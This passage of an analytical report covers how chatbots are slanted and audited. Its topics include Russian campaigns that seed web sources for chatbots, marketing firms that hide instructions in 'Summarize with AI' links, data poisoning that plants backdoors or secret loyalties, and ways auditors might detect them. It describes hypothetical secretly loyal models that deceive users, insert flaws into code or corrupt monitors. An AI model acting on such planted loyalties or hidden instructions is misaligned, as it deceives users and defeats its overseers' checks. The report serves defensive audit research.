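Hardly anyone reads most of these articles, which is one reason researchers suspect they are meant for software. Meduza (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded in March 2025 that the network was deliberately targeting the material chatbots retrieve. The American Sunlight Project, which coined the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic, was more cautious. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article by its researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, refers to a "potential intent".

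Volný relays an analysis by Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, who found that Telegram channels made up 80% of the German edition's sources and that the edition had published over 800,000 articles in three years. That is about 730 a day on average, although by June 2026 the rate had dropped to about 100.

Evidence of intent is stronger for a second operation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), published by Bloomberg, covers 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that the United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin disinformation. A planning document dated 15 January 2026 describes a project for Germany that already had 200,000 web pages. It set monthly goals of editing 100 articles for search engines and "training" six AI platforms with edited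 articles. Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen*, which draws on reporting by the German site t-online, describes the project as a German clone of Wikipedia and gives a figure of about 500 edited articles a month. The two figures may come from different goals in the same plan.

The files are probably genuine. Bloomberg used old internet address records to confirm that 42 websites in the leaked screenshots existed, and Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins University professor who studied an earlier leak from the agency, told t-online that he had little doubt. But outsiders can't verify the figure of 200,000 pages or check whether any chatbot has cited them, because the plan doesn't name the German websites. The agency also reports to officials who approve its funding, so it has an obvious incentive to make its projects sound large.

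A parallel project in Armenia left more evidence. The agency proposed an altered copy of Wikipedia, including invented crimes by a leading politician, and expected 5,000 visitors a day within three months. Bloomberg found three such sites, created in January 2026 and hosted at the same address. Their host suspended them on 9 June, two days after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, a target of Russian false stories, decisively won an election. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the foundation that supports Wikipedia, doubts that such copies can succeed for long, because they lack the editors to keep them current.

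These projects build on an older tactic, which The Cipher Brief traces to years of Russian work on ordinary search results, including the use of pseudo-think-tanks. The Social Design Agency also has a pseudo-think-tank, whose website rewrites articles from established journals to suit the Kremlin. One of its lead pieces reported that Europe was in political and economic crisis, a conclusion the original French paper didn't reach.

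### How often chatbots repeat planted claims

The published rates range from 5% to about 70%, mostly because researchers asked different questions. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network in March 2025 and found that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* challenged NewsGuard's result. On 22 April 2025, its researchers entered 13 questions in ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and by the study's percentages 14 of those came from Gemini. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of these used the site to support a false claim. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for publishing too little of its method, using obscure questions designed to get past safety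 filters, and counting answers that labelled a claim as disinformation.

The proposed explanation for the citations of Pravda sites is data voids, subjects with so few good sources that a search returns whatever exists. All 34 citations came from the ten narrow questions, which matched specific stories on the network. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none.

This is good evidence about where planted text works, but weaker evidence that nobody planted it. The effect of slanted sources depends on the planted share of the documents on a topic. Five planted articles make up 4.8% of the material on a subject with 100 genuine articles and 83% on a subject with one. A campaign would therefore succeed first on obscure subjects, which is the pattern the researchers found. There's no reason to expect Pravda citations across all kinds of question, which they reason successful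 grooming would produce. They acknowledge that someone can create a data void artificially, and Lawfare describes how the Russian operation Storm-1516 spreads a story through so many fringe outlets that its wording eventually appears in search results. The World Economic Forum warns that swarms of AI agents could soon fill such gaps quickly.

Later tests fit this reading. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. Each model gave 128 relevant answers, and about 70% of them repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. That figure describes the worst conditions, and most users will seldom ask such questions.

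The research group Demos tested material from a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin created and the EU has sanctioned. Euronews (2026) reports that the researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles, including a claim that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Miller (2026), who led the study, reports in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of 3,000 answers from five leading models served the foundation's aim, and a further 30.9% discussed its claims without warning about the source. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) adds that 52% rebutted the claims, and that Mistral's model confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations. Mistral and OpenAI replied that they work to filter out such material.

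The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots play along with leading questions about invented stories roughly one time in six, but says Demos has not shown that Russia built the websites to influence AI. This objection matters more for judging the operation's purpose than for a user who gets the false answer.

The largest study suggests that new sites built for chatbots may be a small part of the problem. The study, which the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence published in November 2026, analysed 31,739 answers about elections in Latvia and Sweden from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports how often the answers cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences.

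| Language of the question | Latvian election | Swedish election |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 20.9% |
| English | 9.8% | 0.6% or less |
| The country's main language | 4% | 0.6% or less |

Of 4,531 such citations, only 44 (1%) were to the Pravda network. The chatbots cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state news agency Sputnik and long-established Russian-language sites far more often. They also cited Ruwiki, a Russian copy of Wikipedia whose editors have removed or altered material unwelcome to the Kremlin. None of these sources needed a new campaign aimed at AI to be cited. The wording of the question also had an effect. When users asked about discrimination against Russian speakers in Latvia, 80% of answers cited a source of this kind, compared with 56.7% for a neutral question about minority-language rights.

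An answer can cite a source without agreeing with it, and the study didn't show that the answers repeated false claims or changed anyone's vote. But readers got little help in judging the sources, because only 42 of the 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media named the outlet in the text.

Other counts are low too. NDR found that chatbots cited the Pravda network in two of 30 queries. Delo's *Kako za 50 centov okužijo umetno inteligenco z lažmi Kremlja* reports that a research project called Dosimeter found disinformation contamination rates of 5% in Germany and 12.5% in the United States. These studies suggest that a foreign state can place its claims in answers to narrow questions fairly reliably, but has much less success on subjects that the mainstream press covers well.

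### When planted text reaches the weights

Chatbots search the same web that developers crawl for training data, so one article can reach both a chatbot's search results and its training data. The developers of TildeOpen removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their Russian-language data because they feared the model would otherwise absorb one-sided content, such as justifications of the war against Ukraine. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg that smaller languages are at particular risk because safety teams may lack people who can read them well enough to keep manipulative sources out of the training data.

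An attacker may need very little text to plant a backdoor. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, about 250 documents were enough for a simple one. According to Volný, the number didn't depend on the size of the model or the amount of clean text around the documents, at least among the models tested. If attackers needed a fixed percentage of the training data, as one might have expected before the experiment, large models would be much harder to poison. At its 2024 rate of roughly 410 articles an hour, the Pravda network publishes 250 articles in less than an hour.

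The comparison overstates the network's ability to influence a model, though. The researchers wrote their documents to teach one specific reaction to one specific trigger, while the network reposts general propaganda that contains no trigger and teaches no single reaction. A political lean also has to compete with everything else in the training data on the subject, and a complex loyalty, like the one Lamerton and Roger planted, takes far more examples than a simple backdoor.

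An outsider who tries to alter a model's weights also doesn't know which pages a developer's crawler will collect, which of them the filters will discard, or whether later training will remove the effect. Any effect would appear only in a model released months later. If he plants a source for retrieval instead, he can question the chatbot a few days later and check its citations. A state that wants visible results for its budget would therefore prefer retrieval, and might regard any effect on the weights as a bonus. No public evidence shows that the Pravda network has changed any major model's weights. Audits of its influence tested chatbots that search the web, so they can't separate what the model learned in training from what it had just retrieved.

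### Advertisers and reputation firms

Companies also sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of making AI systems more likely to find, cite or recommend a client's material. Miller counts more than 50 firms that offer it and cites a forecast that the market will grow from $1.01 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034.

*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the conflict of interest with a user who asks ChatGPT for the best office chair. The user wants neutral advice and the platform wants to give a helpful answer, but a chair maker has hired a GEO firm to get its product into the reply. Wen and colleagues are concerned about undisclosed influence. If the firm spreads favourable posts over several popular sites, the chatbot may present them as independent evidence, without the label an advertisement would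 carry. They don't regard hiring a GEO firm as harmful in itself, and improving one's own website is ordinary marketing.

Wen and colleagues cite Microsoft's discovery that some firms hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" links to make assistants recommend particular companies. International Intrigue reports 31 such firms, in fields including finance, food and health. The instructions reach the assistant when a user clicks the link, so they change neither its weights nor the ranking of its sources. Wen and colleagues also mention a 2026 incident in China, recorded by the OECD, in which chatbots allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products after a poisoning campaign of this type.

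It's unclear how well GEO works. Of the five academic methods that Wen and colleagues compare, researchers tested only one on live answer engines, using websites they had set up themselves. Tests of the other four assumed that the search would find the planted text, which is the difficult part in practice. GEO firms measure results on live systems, but they reveal little about their methods and have an interest in reporting success.

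An advertiser would gain little from an implant. A campaign for a chair lasts a season, any model that learned to favour the chair would appear after the campaign ended, and rivals' advertising would enter the same training data. Exposure would harm an advertiser less than the other actors, since a company can blame an overeager marketing contractor. The greater risk is that a chatbot stops citing the sites where the company paid for posts, as ChatGPT largely did with Reddit.

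### Principals who want an agent

The actors discussed so far want a chatbot to tell people something. Others would want an AI system to act for them, such as by leaving a weakness in a foreign ministry's software, passing on information or delaying a rival's project. Slanted sources can't give a system such aims, so these actors would need an implant.

The argument for weight-level implants is strongest for models that help build other models. If a secretly loyal model did most of the training of its successor, it might pass on its loyalty without the principal doing anything more. A retrieval filter can't spread this way because someone has to add it to each new product.

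A principal has a reason to wait until models can pass a planted loyalty on to their successors. Until then, he has to plant it again in each new model and risk discovery each time. Suppose each attempt carries a 20% chance of being caught. Over five generations, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With a model that could pass the loyalty on, he would run the 20% risk once, plus any risk of the model being caught passing it on. If principals reason this way, the absence of known cases today is weak evidence about the danger once AI systems can run AI research on their own.

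In this scenario, company leaders and states are the most worrying actors. Senior executives and technical leads have direct access to the training systems, can use versions of a model without its usual safety restrictions, and may be able to bypass checks that would stop a junior colleague. They would also be among the last people AI replaced, so they would still be in place when an implant became most valuable. By then, several states may have agents inside the leading companies. A state that subverted a widely used American model could gain power over the United States without many Americans knowing. Exposure would deter a state less than it would deter an employee, because a company can fire an employee and a court can try them, but neither can do much to a foreign intelligence service, which may also still have other agents inside.

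Parts of this forecast may be wrong. Companies keep training their models after release, which could weaken a loyalty unless the principal also trained the model to resist change. The loyalty might also spread beyond its purpose. Someone who wanted a model to favour North Korea on nuclear policy might get one that praised dictatorships in general, which users would soon notice. The narrow loyalties that researchers have planted so far haven't spread like this, so users may not be able to rely on such signs for long. A better safeguard is that one principal is unlikely to have reached every developer. A buyer could have models from three companies check each other's work, and an implant in one might show up as a disagreement. That would fail if one company's model were so far ahead that no rival's model could check its work.

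### How well the general claim holds

Operators and, in many cases, a developer's leadership would prefer slanted retrieval to weight-level implants. Both control a product, and slanting its sources takes few resources and can shape opinion for as long as they need. This preference doesn't fit a principal who wants an obedient agent. It fits governments only loosely, since they can order both methods at home and would depend on implants to influence users of exported models.

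The many operations by outsiders are poor evidence that actors prefer slanted retrieval. The Social Design Agency publishes articles because it has no access to OpenAI's servers. Its choice would be evidence of a preference only if it could use either method. Outsiders also get few of the benefits that make slanted retrieval attractive to whoever controls the chatbot, such as quick reversal.

The developer's row would be the best test, but it has almost no documented cases. The public record contains several slants and no confirmed implant in a widely used chatbot, partly because outsiders can find a sentence in a prompt or a run of links to one newspaper much more easily than a narrow tendency in the weights. If investigators had an independent 5% chance of discovering each implant, the chance that they would miss all k implants in use would be 0.95ᵏ, or about 51% for 13 implants.

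## What this means for audit priorities

An auditor with a limited number of days has to divide them between a chatbot's sources and its weights. To do so, she can estimate how much harm one more day would prevent on each layer:

V = p × H × d

Here p is the chance that someone is slanting the layer, H is the harm if nobody notices, and d is the chance that the extra day exposes a slant the audit would otherwise miss. V is the average harm the day prevents, assuming somebody acts on the finding. Harm can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same for both layers.

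In an example with invented numbers, an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is slanting a popular chatbot's retrieval and a 1% chance that its weights contain an implant. She sets the harm at 10 for slanted sources and 200 for an implant, which can also affect answers that involve no search. She thinks an extra day of auditing would have a 5% chance of exposing slanted sources and a 1% chance of exposing an implant.

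- Retrieval: 0.10 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.05
- Weights: 0.01 × 200 × 0.01 = 0.02

The next day of auditing should go to retrieval, where it prevents two and a half times as much harm as a day spent on implants. Implants become the higher priority if the harm from one exceeds 500, the point at which a day on either prevents the same harm (0.01 × 500 × 0.01 = 0.05). They also become the higher priority if the chance of an implant is above 2.5% instead of 1%, and nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell the two apart. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which guess the priorities depend on than for setting them.

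### Why the weights may still get more days

Retrieval can come first and still get the smaller part of the budget, because each day spent on a layer leaves less to find. Suppose every day has the same chance d of exposing a slant that survived the earlier days. After n days, the value of the next one is:

V = p × H × d × (1 − d)ⁿ

With the numbers above, the value of another day on retrieval falls below 0.02 after 18 days. From then on, the auditor should split her time so that an extra day would be worth about the same on either layer.

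| Days in the budget | Days on retrieval | Days on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 31 | 69 |

With 100 days, the auditor spends more than twice as many on the weights as on retrieval, because she uses up the easy finds in the sources first. But assuming a constant d favours the weights, since an auditor who can only question the model soon runs out of new questions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, such questioning found nothing unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured. The 1% therefore depends on access to the training data or the model's internals. Without that access, d for the weights is close to zero for a narrow implant, and an outside auditor would do better to spend nearly all her days on the sources and answers.

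### How the product changes the order

The harm depends on what the product does, so the table keeps the auditor's numbers and changes only the harm. The second row assumes that 14.4% of answers involve a search, the rate Ahrefs found for people who use ChatGPT without logging in.

| Product | Retrieval | Weights | First priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that searches for every answer | 0.10 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.01 × 200 × 0.01 = 0.02 | Retrieval |
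| A chatbot that searches for 14.4% of answers | 0.10 × 1.44 × 0.05 = 0.007 | 0.01 × 200 × 0.01 = 0.02 | Weights |
| An agent that helps to build later models | 0.10 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.01 × 2,000 × 0.01 = 0.20 | Weights |

On these figures, auditing retrieval should come before auditing the weights only if the chatbot searches for more than 40% of its answers. An auditor should therefore start by measuring the search rate on the topics she cares about, since this takes little effort and the result can change which audit comes first.

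### The argument for starting with the weights

Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, want researchers to prioritize hidden loyalties, mainly because the potential harm is so large. In their summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, they point out that AI models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support operational targeting. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence poisoning a coding agent in 2028 so that it adds subtle flaws to American software. The developer finds out nine months later, and by then nobody can tell which of the code written in that time is safe. That would be far more harmful than a slanted answer about rent control, and it would justify a very large H.

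Kwon and colleagues also argue that present defences are weak, which is relevant to d. Training data that looks harmless can pass on a trait, so reading the data isn't enough. Investigators who look inside the model may struggle to tell loyalty to a person from ordinary knowledge about them. Developers can use a second model to monitor the first, but somebody with access to the training system could corrupt the monitor too. In one experiment cited in the summary, 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens for harmful content.

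A low d today may be a reason to invest in better methods. Forethought believes that poisoned training data becomes potentially catastrophic only once AI systems do AI research as well as human experts, but it wants defensive research to start earlier so that the techniques are ready in time. If the only reliable defence is a full record of all training data, companies will need to build the recording system well in advance. The formula for V leaves out the benefit of developing methods early because it includes only what a day of auditing finds now.

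Under the weights-first position, auditors can also shorten the search by testing only high-priority principals. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts their number at about 25, mainly senior officials of adversarial and allied states and the heads of AI companies. Including every insider with access to training systems would raise the number to between 500 and 2,000. With 50 conditions per principal and 20 conversations per pair, 25 principals would take 25,000 conversations, while 2,000 would take two million. The short list would miss a loyalty to anyone not on it, such as an association of landlords.

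The weakest point in this position is p, the probability that someone has already planted an implant. The same essay predicts that attackers will wait until AI systems can train their successors, which implies a low p for today's models. But it also says every leading AI company is racing to reach that point, so an auditor who ranks weight audits second this year should repeat the calculation often.

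### The argument for starting with sources and answers

Klonick and DiResta worry instead that routine product decisions can skew sources with no malign actor involved, and that no "ingredient label" shows what went into an AI system's picture of the world. An auditor who shares this concern would count accidental skews as well as deliberate ones, which might raise p for retrieval from 0.10 to 0.50 and the value of a day from 0.05 to 0.25. She should probably also lower H, since an accidental skew, such as outdated articles from a frozen encyclopedia, pushes readers in no particular direction.

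Their comparison with Wikipedia suggests that such an auditor would ask AI companies for a public record of how they choose sources. Wikipedia's editors have biases and make mistakes, but anyone can challenge them because every edit, reversal and argument is public. AI companies publish no comparable record.

Wen and colleagues, who study how marketing firms influence chatbots, similarly argue for "answer-level governance", which means judging a system by the answers people receive and the evidence behind them, as well as testing the model. They call people's ability to understand and challenge how a system selected its recommendations "contestability". They argue that links alone don't provide this because they leave out the sources that a filter rejected.

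A small change to retrieval may do a lot of harm. A search passes only its top few documents to the model, so slightly lowering the score of a page near the cut-off can exclude it. If many people use the same system, they all lose that page at once.

Wen and colleagues asked seven OpenAI and Google models 30 questions, then asked each question again in slightly different words. All three Gemini models changed their cited websites on every question, while GPT-5.4 did so on 83.3% and the older GPT-4o on 13.3%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the average overlap between the two lists of websites was only 0.131 on the Jaccard index. The test can't show how much of this change came from the wording, because chatbots' sources vary even between identical questions and the researchers don't report repeating any question word for word.

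Wen and colleagues argue that filters for manipulated pages mostly target false or malicious text, while commercial influence often works through accurate pages. They are answering defenders of the present system, who say better filters will keep manipulated pages out. The stance-poisoning experiment supports Wen and colleagues on this point, since its planted documents made claims that their sources backed up.

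Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from fearing different harms. A model that serves a hidden principal could do far more damage, but skewed sources are already common and outsiders can start looking for them now. Audits should give more weight to skewed sources in chatbots that mainly search and inform, and to hidden principals in systems that write code, handle government work or train other models.

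Forethought treats the risk that someone swaps in an altered model as purely a security problem, which machine-learning techniques can't solve. An auditor could check for a swap by comparing, at unannounced times, a digital fingerprint of the weights and prompt in use with that of the versions she tested. If the company included its source rules in the fingerprint, the same check would also reveal an unrecorded filter.

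### Search on, search off, and balanced sources

The simplest check for slanted sources is to ask the same questions with search on and off. Suppose an auditor asks 200 questions about housing policy and gets an average stance score of +0.05 with search off and −0.30 with it on. Each answer scores between −1 and +1, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.10, and a gap of 0.35 is too large to attribute to chance.

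The gap shows that searching changed the answers, but there may be a good reason, since an unbiased search would find a study published after the model's training. The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing disputes with little recent news. Operators who build on a model can leave out the search tool, but users of a finished app may be unable to turn it off.

She can then give the model a balanced set of documents, like the one Yang and colleagues built, to measure how much of the gap came from the choice of sources. If the score returns to −0.05, the mix of sources accounted for 0.25 of the 0.35, and the remaining 0.10 is within the margin of error. A lean that stays with balanced sources must come from the weights or the prompt, so one day's work gives evidence about both layers.

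The auditor can run this second check only if the controller lets her write the model's input, and someone has to decide what counts as balanced. The check also can't distinguish a deliberate slant from an accidental one. It would not have explained Grok 4's searches for Musk's views either. With search off or a fixed set of documents, Grok could not have looked him up, so the slant would have disappeared and the auditor might have blamed the search engine. The slant came from the model's search queries, so she would need to see them to find the cause.

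### Repeating the questions

Repeated questions can expose a slant that applies only in some places or for a limited time. Wen and colleagues suggest that auditors put a sample of questions, sorted by topic, to several chatbots every day for two weeks and then weekly, and keep the answers and citations. They would track each website's share of the citations, how often it comes first and how long it keeps its place.

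An auditor who checks too rarely can miss short-lived slants. If a slant lasts L days and she checks every T days, the chance that a check falls within it is L / T, up to a maximum of 1. A monthly check would have a 47% chance of falling within a two-week slant before a vote, while a weekly check would be certain to. Even a weekly check would miss a three-day slant more often than not. Extra rounds just before elections and council votes would therefore be more useful than the same number spread over the year.

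Wen and colleagues estimate that an audit through public interfaces costs roughly $50 to $300, although their breakdown gives $325 for 10,000 questions when it includes answers from GPT-5.4. At that rate, the 60,000 answers needed to cover 600 combinations of region, language and user would cost about $1,950, and repeating them weekly for a year would cost about $101,000. A regulator could afford that, but most newspapers could not. These figures also exclude the cost of believable accounts in each region.

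By repeating questions, an auditor can learn that the sources changed, and where and when, but not why. She should first ask identical questions several times to learn how much the citations vary on their own, or she will mistake that variation for a slant.

### Records that the controller keeps

Keeping retrieval logs would improve the chance of catching a slant more than any of these tests. An auditor could draw a random sample of the answers people actually received instead of guessing which questions matter. If a slant affected 0.3% of answers, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one slanted answer. She could also sort the log by city or date without having to create fake users.

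If logs raised the daily chance of detection from 5% to 20%, the value of a day spent auditing retrieval in the first example would rise from 0.05 to 0.20. An implant would then take priority only if its harm exceeded 2,000.

A log of search results omits anything a filter removed beforehand, so the software should record the candidates before and after each filter. The controller could also alter the log afterwards, so it should send a fingerprint of each day's entries to an outside body when it records them. Entries edited later would not match the fingerprint. Logs contain personal questions, but an auditor rarely needs names, so the company can remove them before she reads the logs.

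A dated record of changes to the source rules complements the log. Each entry would give the old rule, the new one, the time, who made the change and why. The auditor could ask about any changes that coincide with outside events. The record wouldn't cover changes that a search supplier made to its own index, and an employee could give a false reason for an exclusion, such as "spam control". But investigators could compare that written reason with the sites that disappeared.

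Companies could also disclose what they exclude. Wen and colleagues want regulators to require a general account of which sources are eligible, how the system filters them and how it picks citations. They think companies can do this without exposing sensitive details. They also propose a "Why this answer" panel and a button that shows the user an alternative set of evidence.

If companies disclosed which sites they block, publishers could do part of the auditor's work. An outside auditor would need to count thousands of citations to show that a local tenants' organisation was missing, but the organisation could look up its own name in seconds. A full public list would help spammers learn what gets them blocked, so a company might instead let site owners check only their own sites. Neither approach would reveal that the system admits a page but always ranks it last. Where an operator uses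 a list of permitted sites, that list is the useful one to disclose, because every other site is excluded.

### What present audit duties cover

Few of these checks are compulsory anywhere. The main laws differ in whether they cover the model alone or the product with its search.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it covers | Checks it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | The developer | The model | Risk management and technical documentation, depending on the model |
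| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative systems | Companies that supply or use the system | The product with its search | None on a regular schedule |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines, including ChatGPT | The product with its search | An outside audit every year |
| Illinois act | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The model, for catastrophic risks | An outside audit every year from 2028 |
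| California's law on large developers | The developer | The developer's models | Transparency, safety and reporting duties |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Models in training and deployment | Outside assessments, with no fixed method |

Only the European Union's Digital Services Act combines regular outside audits with coverage of a chatbot's search. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the European Commission calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions partly by searching the web. OpenAI must assess risks, including those to elections and fundamental rights, and the Commission can examine the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine"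 In The EU*.

The annual audit may not involve any of the tests above. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* describes the audit's purpose as verifying that the company's risk assessments and remedies are adequate, so an auditor could approve a well-argued assessment without querying ChatGPT. The act also lets vetted researchers request data from the company, which may be a better way to get retrieval logs. Services that use recommender systems must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. If the Commission applies this requirement to ChatGPT's choice of sources, an auditor could look for targeting by comparing the sources a user gets with and without profiling.

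The act's definition of a search engine leaves out many chatbots. Vermeulen and Lemoine quote it as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites". A chatbot that searches only its operator's documents or a short list of approved sites seems to fall outside it, even though limiting search to a short list is one of the easiest ways to slant answers. Most such products would also fall below the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU.

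The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the developer, and according to Mondaq, the two laws don't correspond neatly. A developer could document its model thoroughly and still slant the search it adds to the finished product. The act's ban on manipulation applies to the whole system, but it covers only serious cases and doesn't require routine inspections that would find them.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Illinois was the first state to require developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signature, sets the bill's scope by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic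 risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping control.

Slanted sources fall outside this for several reasons. They would seldom cause harm of that size in one incident. The bill also excludes information that people could get in similar form from public sources, and retrieval mostly passes on published pages. It excludes harm from other software that works with the model, such as a search filter, unless the model materially contributed. An operator that rents a model and writes its own block list also isn't a frontier developer.

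The bill does more about implants. Developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders or outsiders, and how they manage the risks of using their own models internally. The second duty matters for models that help to build other models. But the auditor checks compliance with these requirements, which is different from searching the model for a hidden loyalty. If the company's own leaders ordered the implant, the company could argue that the change was authorised. The bill's definition of a safety incident has a similar gap, because it covers a model that deceives its developer but not one that deceives users on the developer's behalf.

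Levi and colleagues list California and New York as the two states that had already placed transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers, and say Illinois went further by adding an annual outside audit. California's legislature has separately considered rules for the people who audit AI systems. Such rules can raise the quality of audits, but a qualified auditor still examines only what the client or the law asks for, which may be the model but not its search system.

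Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its text at length. Each company commits to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models "during training and deployment", and the text names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking. A weight-level implant could count as a failure of alignment, but the quoted commitments don't mention search, sources or the fairness of answers.

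An outside auditor or evaluator must then assess whether the company's controls are working "as intended". That wording works for accidents and rogue employees, but if the leadership wants the slant, a control that produces it is also working as intended. The signatories have left room to add to the list. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and that the companies will meet regularly to agree standards. Those standards could include a dated record of source rules.

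If a city's housing office buys a small chatbot from a local operator, and the chatbot searches 40 approved websites, none of these rules would require a regular outside check. The office would have to require one in its contract. It could ask for the list of sites, a dated record of changes to that list, retrieval logs for a fixed period, and the right to run the same questions with the operator's sources and with a balanced set of sources.
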